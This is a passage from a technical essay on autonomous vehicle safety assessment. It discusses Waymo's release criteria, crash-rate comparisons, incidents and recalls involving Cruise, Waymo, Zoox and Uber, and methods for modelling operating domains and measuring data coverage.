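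| Operation after release | Field safety | Monitors the fleet for new risks and can suspend the service |

Waymo does not treat a low crash rate as enough, since only the first group of criteria is mainly about crashes. But Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets for any of the twelve. They argue that industry and regulators must work out which measures to use before they can agree on minimum values. They also write that the criteria are "not intended to be sufficient", because a company needs processes, staff and tools that the paper does not describe.

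At Waymo, the expert in charge of each method recommends a target, a committee of senior leaders reviews it, and a Safety Board approves it before the evaluation starts. Setting the targets in advance should make it harder to relax them once the results are in, but outsiders still cannot tell how strict they are. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), an earlier Waymo paper, bases the definition of safety on public consensus about acceptable risk, but the public can hardly agree to targets it has not seen.

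Some of the criteria are also averages. In collision avoidance testing, Waymo grades the system on groups of scenarios, and each scenario counts for or against the system depending on whether the system did better or worse than the model driver. A good result in one scenario can therefore offset a bad one in the same group. Waymo separates conflicts with other vehicles from conflicts with vulnerable road users, so avoiding cars well can't make up for hitting cyclists. But good responses to adults could still offset a poor response to a child, unless the two are in separate groups.

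Favarò and colleagues also explain why Waymo combines aggregate measures, such as the estimated reduction in injuries, with judgments of single events, such as whether the vehicle obeyed a particular traffic rule. They call the choice between the two a false one, arguing that no single method covers the whole range of risks with adequate confidence and that nobody can yet combine risks from such different sources into one number. They also object to treating aggregate measures and single-event judgments as opposing moral philosophies, one concerned with outcomes and the other with principles.

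Waymo's final decision on a release is qualitative. No criterion formally outranks the others, and one failing indicator seldom blocks a release, although single events have done so. The Safety Board can also approve a release but limit where and how far the vehicles drive.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) write in *Rise of the machines*, a study of robotaxi crashes, that the dragging probably injured her further.

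The software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, and Cruise had designed the vehicle to pull over after side collisions. Pulling over is often sensible, because a car stopped in the road may cause a second crash. But the requirement did not say that the vehicle must not move until it has ruled out that someone is trapped. In ISO's terms, the misjudged impact was a performance insufficiency and the missing condition was a specification insufficiency. With that condition in place, the misjudgment would have done much less damage.

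A limit on crash rates could not have exposed this problem. The crash counts as one collision with a pedestrian whether or not the car moves afterwards, and a tally of crashes that were the robotaxi's fault might omit it because another driver started the crash.

Cruise stopped driverless operation that month. In November it recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software so that they would stay where they were after such a collision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, later imposed a consent order on Cruise for not fully reporting the crash. Waymo's published criteria do not mention behaviour after a collision either, though its hazard analysis would cover this if someone identified the hazard. NHTSA is now preparing guidance that includes behaviour after a collision.

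### Stopped school buses

Drivers in the US must stop for a school bus that has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo vehicle slowed to 5 mph for such a bus and then drove on before the arm had folded back. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo found the event through its own monitoring, and it was the first known case of a wider fault. The recall covers driverless software releases from 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, the 5 November release. It does not cover older software, so an update seems to have introduced the fault.

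A vehicle that illegally passes a school bus usually hits nobody, so the event rarely counts towards its crash rate. Traffic law covers this behaviour, and Waymo has a criterion for following traffic law, so the weakness was probably in how Waymo tested this rule or in the score it accepted. Nobody outside the company can tell which, because Waymo has not published its targets.

The choice of unit also affects how serious a violation rate seems. Favarò and colleagues allow Waymo to measure compliance as violations per mile or as successes per encounter. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles, meets 1,000 stopped school buses and wrongly passes 20 of them. One violation every 50,000 miles sounds rare, but one for every 50 stopped buses would alarm a parent whose child crosses in front of a school bus twice a day.

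Investigations continued after the new software was introduced. In July 2026, CNA's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* reported that NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board were investigating incidents with Waymo vehicles, including some in which the vehicles passed stopped school buses in Texas.

### Emergency scenes

In a letter to developers dated 8 July, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", a term that in ISO 21448 covers both specification and performance insufficiencies. It also rejected the defence that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

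When a robotaxi delays an emergency vehicle, most of the harm falls on people elsewhere, such as a patient waiting for the ambulance or a family in a burning flat. Crash statistics do not include them. Waymo's criterion on impeded progress comes closest to covering this harm because it includes delays to other vehicles, but its published wording does not single out emergency vehicles. If Waymo simply added up minutes of delay, a two-minute delay to a fire engine would count the same as a two-minute delay to a delivery van.

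Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, recalled all 105 of its vehicles after a single event, to improve how their software detects and responds to heavy smoke. On 20 June an unoccupied vehicle drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker guided it back out, and the firefighters then put out cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* records that Zoox looked for similar events and found none. One event is very weak evidence about a rate, so the recall must rest on a judgment that the behaviour was unacceptable in itself.

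Waymo corrected its vehicles' behaviour in stages. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* describes an update to help the vehicles recognise construction zones on freeways. The update also improved their response to emergency vehicles, but only when a vehicle detects that it may be in a construction zone. Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June 2026. Five months later, it issued two more recalls on the same day. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles had entered closed freeway lanes and had not stayed stopped when police officers signalled them to. The recalls covered the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

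In its letter, NHTSA tells developers to fix the problem but gives no figure for how quickly a vehicle must clear the way or how often it may fail. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in a later speech, *SAE ATS Keynote*, that it was not fair to keep taking enforcement action "while remaining silent on expectations". NHTSA is drafting guidance chapters on subjects including first responders, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. It has also set up a consortium with the engineering society SAE to develop tests of driving competence, with the first standards due within a year and the rest of the work within three. Until then, a developer can't know in advance what would satisfy the agency.

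### The 2026 crash comparison

Two weeks after NHTSA's letter, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, published the study by Teoh and colleagues. They found that Waymo's driverless vehicles were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years.

Such a study is difficult mainly because companies and people report different things. At the time, robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact to NHTSA, while human drivers report fewer than half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded cases where the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road, or no real crash had occurred. They read the written accounts of the remaining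 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo vehicles without a driver.

Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, whose vehicles had driven about 50 million miles. For human drivers, they used police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the same urban areas, totaling 222 billion miles. They left out freeways because Waymo did not yet drive on them without a driver.

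| | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction runs from 60% to 75%. Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in San Francisco than human drivers did, and people there have a lower crash rate, but this hardly affects the result. Weighting the human crash rates by where Waymo drove still gives a reduction of about 67%.

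A more serious worry is that the researchers had to judge which incidents were reportable, and they call that judgment subjective. They excluded 308 incidents with driverless Waymo vehicles as too minor. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if 139 of these, nearly half, should have been counted. The researchers also counted every "maybe" as a reportable crash. If they had counted only the 25 clear cases, Waymo's rate would have been 88% lower than the human rate. The size of the reduction is therefore uncertain, but the evidence for a reduction in ordinary crashes looks solid.

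The evidence is much weaker for rare and severe crashes. Waymo's vehicles were in no fatal crashes over 50 million miles, a distance in which human drivers would be expected to have about 1.1. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one in three chance of recording none. Showing with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo's mileage has grown steeply since 2024, so later data may settle whether its rate is lower.

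Injury crashes were 81% rarer, partly because 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the comparison were empty. Teoh and colleagues call this a statistical bias, but add that exposing fewer people to injury can reasonably count as a benefit.

### The dispute over what the comparison shows

The safety engineer Philip Koopman has argued against such comparisons for years. Some of his objections concern the accuracy of the figures. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he calls it unfair to compare new vehicles full of safety equipment, driving slowly on good roads, with an average that includes drunk drivers, teenagers and 20-year-old cars. The IIHS study matches city, year and broad type of road, but not vehicle age or time of day.

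Teoh and colleagues reply that the average shows how people actually drive. They consider how well a person could drive a separate and equally legitimate question. The average seems a fair benchmark for a robotaxi that replaces trips in private cars, but it is too lenient for the shuttle, which would replace trained minibus drivers.

Another objection is that past performance may not carry over. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, writes that every software update and every change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience. The school-bus fault supports his point. The study's data end in December 2024, eight months before the first affected release, so none of its 50 million miles were driven with that software. However, Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies found reductions of 64% for Google's self-driving cars and 55% for Waymo. This suggests that the company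 has kept its general crash rate low through many updates, though a single update can still introduce a specific fault.

Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that Waymo said the study confirmed its own analysis, in which its vehicles had 79% fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. The agreement is reassuring about the methods, but it is not really separate evidence because the two analyses cover largely the same driving.

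Koopman also warns that cheap robotaxis could increase traffic so much that total deaths rise even though each mile is safer. Teoh and colleagues accept that more traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit. At the rates they found, however, driving would have to more than triple before police-reportable crashes increased, so this objection is stronger against a system only slightly safer than people.

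His deeper objection is that a better average can hide an unacceptable pattern of harm, even if every figure is right. He imagines that automated cars cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all of the dead are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that ran a red light. Hardly anyone would accept that, despite the lower total. He calls such patterns "risk hot spots" and includes incidents that have not yet hurt anyone, such as blocking a fire station.

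Recalls fill part of this gap because they can address specific faults that a crash-rate criterion would miss, such as the school-bus fault. However, they may not catch a fleet that drives poorly in general. Koopman describes a fleet that drives as well as an average 18-year-old. A crash-rate criterion would catch it because the fleet would crash more than most people do, but there might be no particular defect to recall.

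Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety offices, takes the other side. In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, he says the IIHS study shows why people should judge these vehicles by data from millions of miles and not overreact to a viral video or an isolated incident. This is a good answer to someone who infers from one crash that robotaxis crash more than people, but it does not address NHTSA's complaint about a repeated behaviour, which the IIHS data were never meant to record. Teoh and colleagues themselves say that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a deployment "safe".

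In a reply to a reader who raised the same tension, Koopman concedes that judging robotaxis incident by incident may not be best on purely utilitarian grounds. He expects society to demand it anyway, and thinks it will be years before anyone knows the net effect at scale. His reply is partly a prediction about public opinion, which could turn out wrong without affecting his argument about who bears the risk.

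Koopman's alternative is a set of constraints, and a vehicle that fails any one of them is unacceptable, however well it does on the rest. The constraints include a crash record no worse than that of comparable human-driven vehicles, defensive driving as good as a competent professional's, obedience to road rules except where a deviation is justified, no unresolved defects that would call for a recall, and no substantive increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users. Waymo's review covers many of the same topics, but its leaders weigh the results together, so a weak result on one criterion need not stop a release. Koopman's rule protects minorities better, because a gain for passengers cannot offset a substantive increase in risk for pedestrians.

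It also depends heavily on thresholds that Koopman does not supply, such as how large an increase counts as "substantive". In the IIHS study, Waymo vehicles were in three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, but the confidence interval runs from 62% below to 269% above. Fifty million miles were enough to show that Waymo vehicles crash less often overall, but too few to show whether they meet Koopman's constraint for cyclists, for any threshold within that range.

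## How operating conditions are modelled, and why the models are incomplete

Every safety figure holds only for certain operating conditions. The IIHS comparison, for example, left out freeways. A developer therefore has to describe those conditions precisely enough for two engineers to agree on whether a given moment falls inside them. The shuttle's ODD so far, roughly "daylight, rain but no snow", is too vague for that, because the engineers might disagree about whether dusk counts as daylight or sleet counts as rain.

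### Attributes, ranges and relations

An ODD model lists attributes, such as rainfall, visibility and type of junction, and states which values of each the system must be able to handle. *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) arranges these attributes in a hierarchy and sets requirements for writing an ODD. It includes static attributes, such as road geometry and signs, and dynamic ones, such as weather, light and other traffic. ASAM, an association that develops standards for the car industry, publishes OpenODD, a machine-readable format for ODDs.

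Part of the shuttle's ODD might look like this, in the general style of these formats but with simpler syntax:

```
scenery:
  streets: [Station Road, High Street, Hospital Lane]
  junctions: [traffic lights, give-way]
  parked_vehicles: allowed
environment:
  light: daylight
  rainfall_mm_per_hour: 0 to 5
  snowfall: none
  visibility_m: 50 or more
traffic:
  road_users: [cars, buses, cyclists, pedestrians]
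  shuttle_speed_km_per_hour: 0 to 30
relations:
  - if rainfall > 2, then shuttle_speed <= 20
  - if visibility < 100, then shuttle_speed <= 15
```

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) calls the attributes and their ranges the taxonomy of the ODD, and the relations among attributes its ontology. Without the relations in the last block of the extract, the shuttle could operate in any combination of permitted values. The first relation rules out driving at 25 km/h in rain of 4 mm an hour, although each value is within its permitted range.

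Each moment of operation can be represented as a point $x$ with one coordinate per attribute, and the ODD is the set of points that satisfy every range and every relation. With ranges alone, this set would be a box. Relations remove parts of the box, often along curved boundaries. Suppose the shuttle needs one second to react and then brakes at 1.5 m/s², which is gentle enough for standing passengers. It needs about 10 metres to stop from 15 km/h and about 31 metres from 30 km/h, so the visibility it needs more than triples when its speed doubles. Christensen and colleagues note that models with flat boundaries cannot represent such a relation exactly.

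They also think relations are much harder to specify than ranges. An engineer can look up an aircraft's top speed, but its landing speed depends on the weather and visibility, and some relations involving weather are almost impossible to define in advance.

### The conditions the shuttle actually meets

ISO distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD), which the developer chooses, from the target operational domain, which consists of the conditions where the vehicle will run. Those conditions depend on the town and its weather.

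If it snows in the town on six days a year, snow belongs to the target domain but not to the ODD. The developer can handle this mismatch by keeping the shuttle in its depot on those days. The opposite mismatch, such as an ODD that includes roundabouts when the route has none, is harmless but wasteful.

The dangerous mismatch occurs when the target domain contains something for which the ODD model has no attribute. On carnival day, people walk down the middle of the High Street behind a brass band. The extract still allows the shuttle to set off, because it is light and dry, the street is on the list, and the listed road users include pedestrians. A rule that anything missing from the ODD lies outside it might prevent this, but the shuttle could then never run, because every real street contains something that isn't listed.

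### Where the models fall short

The carnival is one missing attribute, and the height of the sun is a less obvious one. The extract requires daylight, but at eight o'clock on a winter morning the sun may be just above the end of Station Road and wash out the camera image. Every attribute in the model then has a permitted value, even though the road is barely visible to the detector.

A model can also include the right attribute but give it too narrow a range or too broad a category. If the developers describe pedestrians by height and choose a range of 1.2 to 2 metres, the tests will leave out toddlers. The shuttle cannot avoid toddlers by staying in the depot on certain days, as it can with snow. The category "daylight" is too broad because it covers both noon and dusk, so a team that has tested only at noon can report that it has tested in the permitted light.

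A model can also be incomplete because it lists all the relevant attributes but not how they depend on one another. Nolte and colleagues' example of the pedestrian between the parked vans has this kind of gap, because no relation stated that parked vehicles can hide people. In the extract, a third relation could limit the shuttle's speed wherever vehicles are parked close to its lane.

The vehicle's sensors cannot observe some important attributes. The developer might add "no ice" to the ODD, but a camera cannot reliably tell ice from a wet patch. A rule that keeps the shuttle in the depot below 3°C would be easy to enforce, but it would stop the shuttle on cold, dry days when the road is safe, and let it run at 4°C when ice from the night before remains in the shadow of the hospital. ISO's standard excludes requirements for monitoring ODD attributes, so a developer can write a valid ODD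 that the vehicle cannot check.

Finally, a model that was adequate when the developers wrote it can become inadequate. If the hospital opens a clinic for people who have difficulty walking, many more mobility scooters may appear on Hospital Lane. The extract does not list mobility scooters, and it will stay that way unless somebody notices them and updates it.

### Pedestrians outside crossings in Tempe

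On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the conditions under which Uber allowed its cars to be tested in the area. The cars could drive at up to 45 mph on mapped urban and rural roads, but not on highways. They could drive in any light, in most weather except heavy rain and snow, and on most road surfaces except those with accumulated snow. The car that hit the woman approached at about 45 mph on a dry, street-lit road, so the crash happened within these limits.

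None of the limits concerned where pedestrians cross, but Uber's software contained an assumption about it. The software usually assigned a goal to each object it had classified, so it predicted that a car in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crossing. According to the NTSB's report, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The NTSB explains in its final report that the software could still predict that someone would cross there by extrapolating from their measured movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

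Uber's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph. The software first labelled her a vehicle, then changed the label several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each change erased the record of her earlier movement, so the software repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed the software to hold back emergency braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard afterwards if it could no longer avoid the collision.

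Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing between junctions. Uber's operator training covered jaywalkers, but its software did not. The central reservation also had a brick pattern that looked like a path, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

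The missing goal explains only part of the crash. The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was streaming a television show on her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. A rule in the software that pedestrians may cross anywhere would also not have helped much while the software was classifying the pedestrian as a bicycle.

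Uber later made the software account for possible jaywalking and keep an object's history when its label changed, and removed the braking delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake more than four seconds before it. But the new software included all these changes and others, so the simulation does not show how much difference the jaywalking change made.

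### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. The dark lights stopped many of Waymo's vehicles, even though the vehicles already had a rule to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its vehicles drove through more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

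However, when its confidence was low, a vehicle would sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it could proceed, and it would wait for the answer. This had worked in smaller power cuts. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and that they had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above the usual level, the remote workers took longer to answer, and some vehicles stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

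The company recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area during those 11 hours. In more than 96% of them, the vehicle drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or others had to collect it. Waymo points out that some stops were unrelated to dark signals, because vehicles also stopped in ordinary congestion and behind other stationary vehicles. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is almost certainly the number of stops, since only 829 vehicles were in the area. SFCTA also reports that at least three vehicles hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

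Waymo had probably planned for dark signals but not for so many vehicles requesting help with them at once. As a hypothetical example, if remote workers can answer 80 requests a minute, vehicles wait only briefly when 70 requests arrive each minute. When 100 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after ten minutes 200 vehicles are waiting. Repeatedly testing one vehicle at one dark signal would not reveal this delay, because it depends on how many other vehicles need help at the same time. An ODD model that describes only a single vehicle's surroundings has no attribute for the number of other vehicles requesting help.

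In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith makes a similar point about vehicles that blocked one another. Remote workers may need to free particular vehicles first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the company's systems treat each vehicle as independent.

Waymo's remedies also support this explanation, because they in effect give its vehicles a new attribute, the state of the regional power supply. The company now receives an alert when requests about failed signals suddenly increase, and it can mark a whole region as having a power cut. A Waymo manager quoted in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) said that vehicles then do not need to ask for help at dark lights.

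Lost connections could also have delayed the answers, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile phone networks too. Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the volume of requests, but does not explain why it rose so sharply at about 5 pm, five hours after the first signals failed. The sun sets shortly before five in San Francisco in late December, so darkness may have made the vehicles less certain. If so, the modelling also missed a dependence between failed signals and dark streets. Outsiders cannot check these explanations by calculating when the remote workers would have reached their limit, because Waymo refused to tell the city its ratio of remote workers to vehicles.

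The problem was foreseeable, since Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had called for emergency planning that considers overwhelmed remote workers. Waymo says it adopted the confirmation procedure early in its deployment and is now adapting it to the current scale, so the procedure was probably adequate until the fleet grew.

### Inferring the domain from recorded data

If engineers cannot write down every range and relation in advance, they can try to recover them from records of real operation. Christensen and colleagues have developed a method for this. It treats each recorded condition that belongs to the ODD as an anchor point $x_i$ and surrounds it with a kernel, a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance:

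$$\alpha_i(x)=\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}(x-x_i)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the condition an engineer wants to check, and the matrix $\Sigma_i$ determines how quickly the function falls off along each attribute. The method calculates the kernel widths from the distances between neighbouring anchors. Where anchors lie close together, it makes the kernels wide enough to bridge the gaps. It gives an isolated anchor a much narrower kernel, because a single record is weak evidence about the conditions around it.

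The method then combines the kernels of all $N$ anchors into one number between 0 and 1, called the affinity:

$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

A condition counts as inside the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold $\zeta$:

$$\alpha(x)\ge\zeta$$

Suppose the shuttle's records contain only two values of rainfall, 2 and 4 mm an hour, and each kernel has a width of 1 mm an hour. At 3 mm an hour, each kernel has a value of about 0.61, so the affinity is $1-0.39^2$, or about 0.85. At 6 mm an hour, the affinity is about 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, rainfall of 3 mm an hour is inside the ODD and 6 mm an hour is outside, although nobody has decided that the shuttle cannot cope with 6 mm an hour.

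To set the threshold $\zeta$, engineers hold back some of the recorded conditions and choose what share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake. If they choose 10%, the method sets $\zeta$ so that a new condition's affinity has at most a 10% chance of falling below it, assuming the condition comes from the same source as the records. Engineers can also supply conditions they know are outside the ODD. The method then narrows the most influential kernels until the affinity at each of these points is below a separate limit, lower than $\zeta$.

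Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two early versions of a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, one for vertical manoeuvres and one for horizontal. They already knew each system's ODD, so they could check the inferred ODD against it. They generated a million test conditions, half spread evenly over ranges slightly wider than the known ones and half close to recorded conditions.

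| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor points | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Test conditions inside the known ODD | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Threshold for 10% mistaken exclusions | 0.9923 | 0.9861 |
| Precision | above 99% | above 99% |
| Recall at that threshold | 59.2% | 46.1% |

Fewer than 1% of the conditions the method accepted lay outside the known ODD, but it rejected 41% of the valid conditions for the vertical system and 54% for the horizontal one.

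This is consistent with the 10% limit on mistaken exclusions, which applies only to new conditions that resemble the records. Many of the test conditions came from large parts of the known ODD that the records did not cover. An operator who relied on the inferred ODD would be cautious, but might have to switch the system off in many conditions it could handle.

The kernel method is also better at excluding gaps in the data than a convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents that encloses every point. This is useful when each value is safe by itself but some combinations are not. Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the vertical system's records and measured how much of it each method wrongly included. The hull included 54.7% of the test points in the region, and the kernel method included 4.2%. The kernel method's share fell to 0.55% when they supplied the region's recorded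 points as examples of conditions outside the ODD.

However, the method cannot reveal conditions that nobody has recorded. If the shuttle's records come from a mild winter without frost, the inferred ODD will exclude frost, even though the records contain no evidence about whether the detector works in it.

An unrecorded attribute is a more serious problem, because the method has no coordinate for it. If the records do not include the height of the sun, two moments that differ only in that height become the same point and have the same affinity, so the low-sun moment will be inside the ODD if the high-sun moment is. More records with the same attributes would not change this.

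Christensen and colleagues also stress that the inferred ODD shows where data are dense, which may not be where the system is safe. A dangerous condition that occurs in the records stays inside the ODD unless someone marks it as outside. Records of Uber's 50,000 trips along the Tempe route could have placed night driving at 45 mph inside the ODD without showing that the software was bad at handling pedestrians who crossed away from crosswalks. Similarly, Waymo's 7,000 successful passages through dark signals would make dark signals look well covered unless the records also showed how many vehicles were waiting for help.

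The researchers have not yet tested how well the method works when conditions change after the records end, or when records are mislabelled. They present an inferred ODD as one piece of evidence for a safety case and as a supplement to expert judgment.

### Linking attributes by cause

An engineer who knows why conditions occur together can sometimes predict what will happen in a combination that nobody has recorded. Structural causal world models are meant for this kind of reasoning. They apply structural causal models, a formalism that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, to the surroundings in which a system operates. The engineer draws an arrow from each attribute to the attributes it directly affects, and then writes an equation for each one:

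$$X_i=f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i,U_i)$$

Here $X_i$ is an attribute, $\mathrm{PA}_i$ are its direct causes (its "parents" in the diagram), and $U_i$ are influences that the model leaves out. In a model for the shuttle, rain would cause people to open umbrellas and would also leave drops on the camera lens. Either could cause the detector to miss pedestrians.

Suppose the detector misses 2% of pedestrians in dry weather and 12% in rain. Almost everyone in the rainy images has an umbrella, so the developer cannot tell from the records whether the umbrellas or the raindrops on the lens cause the extra misses. A model that contains only correlations can predict more misses in rain, but the developer cannot use it to decide whether to collect images of umbrellas or fit a wiper to the lens.

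With a causal model, the developer can ask what would happen if people carried umbrellas on a dry day. Pearl writes this as $do(\text{umbrella}=\text{yes})$, which means setting the attribute without changing its causes. The developer can test this by asking volunteers with umbrellas to cross a test track in dry weather. If the detector misses 11% of them, umbrellas cause most of the problem. The developer should then expect misses on hot days when people carry parasols, even if the records contain no parasols. A tighter rainfall limit in the ODD would not prevent those misses.

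Causal arrows also make some shared failures easier to see. If an engineer draws arrows from the power supply to every traffic light in a district, and from each dark light to requests for help, the diagram shows that one fault can produce many requests at once. A list that gives only a traffic light's possible states, working or dark, does not show this.

These models take a lot of work to build. With 20 attributes there are 190 pairs, and for each pair engineers must decide whether one attribute directly affects the other and in which direction. Recorded data can help but often fit several diagrams equally well. Rain and umbrellas occur together whichever way the arrow points, so engineers have to draw on physics, experiments or common sense.

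The engineers then need an equation or a table for every attribute. If each attribute has five possible values and three direct causes with five values each, its table needs 500 independent probabilities, so a model with 20 attributes needs 10,000. That is far fewer than the 95 trillion possible combinations of those attributes, but someone still has to estimate and defend the probabilities. If finer ranges gave each attribute ten values, each table would need 9,000 probabilities.

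Modelling feedback takes more work. In San Francisco, waiting vehicles added to the congestion, which may have led to more stops. Standard causal models do not allow such loops, so the engineer has to include a separate copy of the attributes for each moment and connect each moment to the next.

A causal model can still omit an attribute that nobody has thought of, though it sometimes helps engineers notice the omission. If the detector's misses cluster at eight in the morning regardless of rain, umbrellas and every other cause in the diagram, the model is probably missing a cause, and an engineer might think of the sun. Engineers can notice such a pattern only after the detector has missed enough people, in tests or on the road. For the shuttle, a small causal model of the few attributes that affect whether the detector finds pedestrians might well be worth the effort, but a full model of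 the town probably isn't.

### Operating domains for general AI systems

People use general AI models for a much wider range of tasks than vehicles, including writing, programming and medical questions. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes operational design domains (ODDs) for these models too. She argues that such a model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks in general. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular aircraft design rather than assessing all possible aircraft at once.

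Her model has five categories of attributes:

- the field of application
- the people involved, including users and those whose data the system processes
- the parts of the system through which harm can arise, such as its training data or interface
- protected characteristics, such as age and disability
- assets, such as data and computing equipment

Developers would carry out a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Khlaaf's categories are a helpful checklist for this, but most of them, unlike rainfall, have no measurable range. If a developer approves a chatbot for general health information but not for diagnosis, a user can cross that boundary with a single question, and two assessors may disagree about whether the user has crossed it.

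## Measuring whether training and test data cover the operating conditions

A developer can use an ODD model to look for gaps in the data. Coverage is the share of the modelled conditions, or combinations of them, that appears in a dataset. If the shuttle's model divides rainfall into four bands and the training images show only three, the images cover 75% of the bands, and the developer knows which band is missing.

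### What 100% coverage leaves open

A coverage figure can reveal gaps only in the conditions that the model lists. The shuttle's model has no attribute for carnival processions, so the images could cover every value of every attribute and score 100% without showing a procession.

A coarse model also makes a high score easy to reach. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) reports an experiment using highD, a public dataset of cars and trucks filmed by drones at six places on German motorways. The researchers treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated one. Their software found more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as a vehicle cutting in ahead.

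None of the ten categories applied at about a quarter of the recorded moments. An eleventh category, for having no vehicle ahead, would raise coverage from 75% to 100% without any new recordings. De Gelder and colleagues point out that two very broad categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also give 100%, even if they did not describe what the surrounding vehicles did.

This 75% is the share of the data that the categories describe, so it can expose gaps in the model as well as in the data. If someone films the carnival, the procession should appear among the moments that fit no category. This works only if the categories are specific, because a category as broad as "pedestrians in the street" would include the procession.

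In the more usual direction, highD covered all 180 combinations of ten categories and 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left". Each combination appeared at least ten times. None of the combinations involves a pedestrian, so the shuttle's developer could not use this result.

### Counting combinations

A detector may work in rain and in darkness but fail when it is dark and raining, so developers also want the data to cover combinations of conditions. If a model of the operating conditions has ten attributes with four values each, there are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, full combinations, which is too many to collect and label images for.

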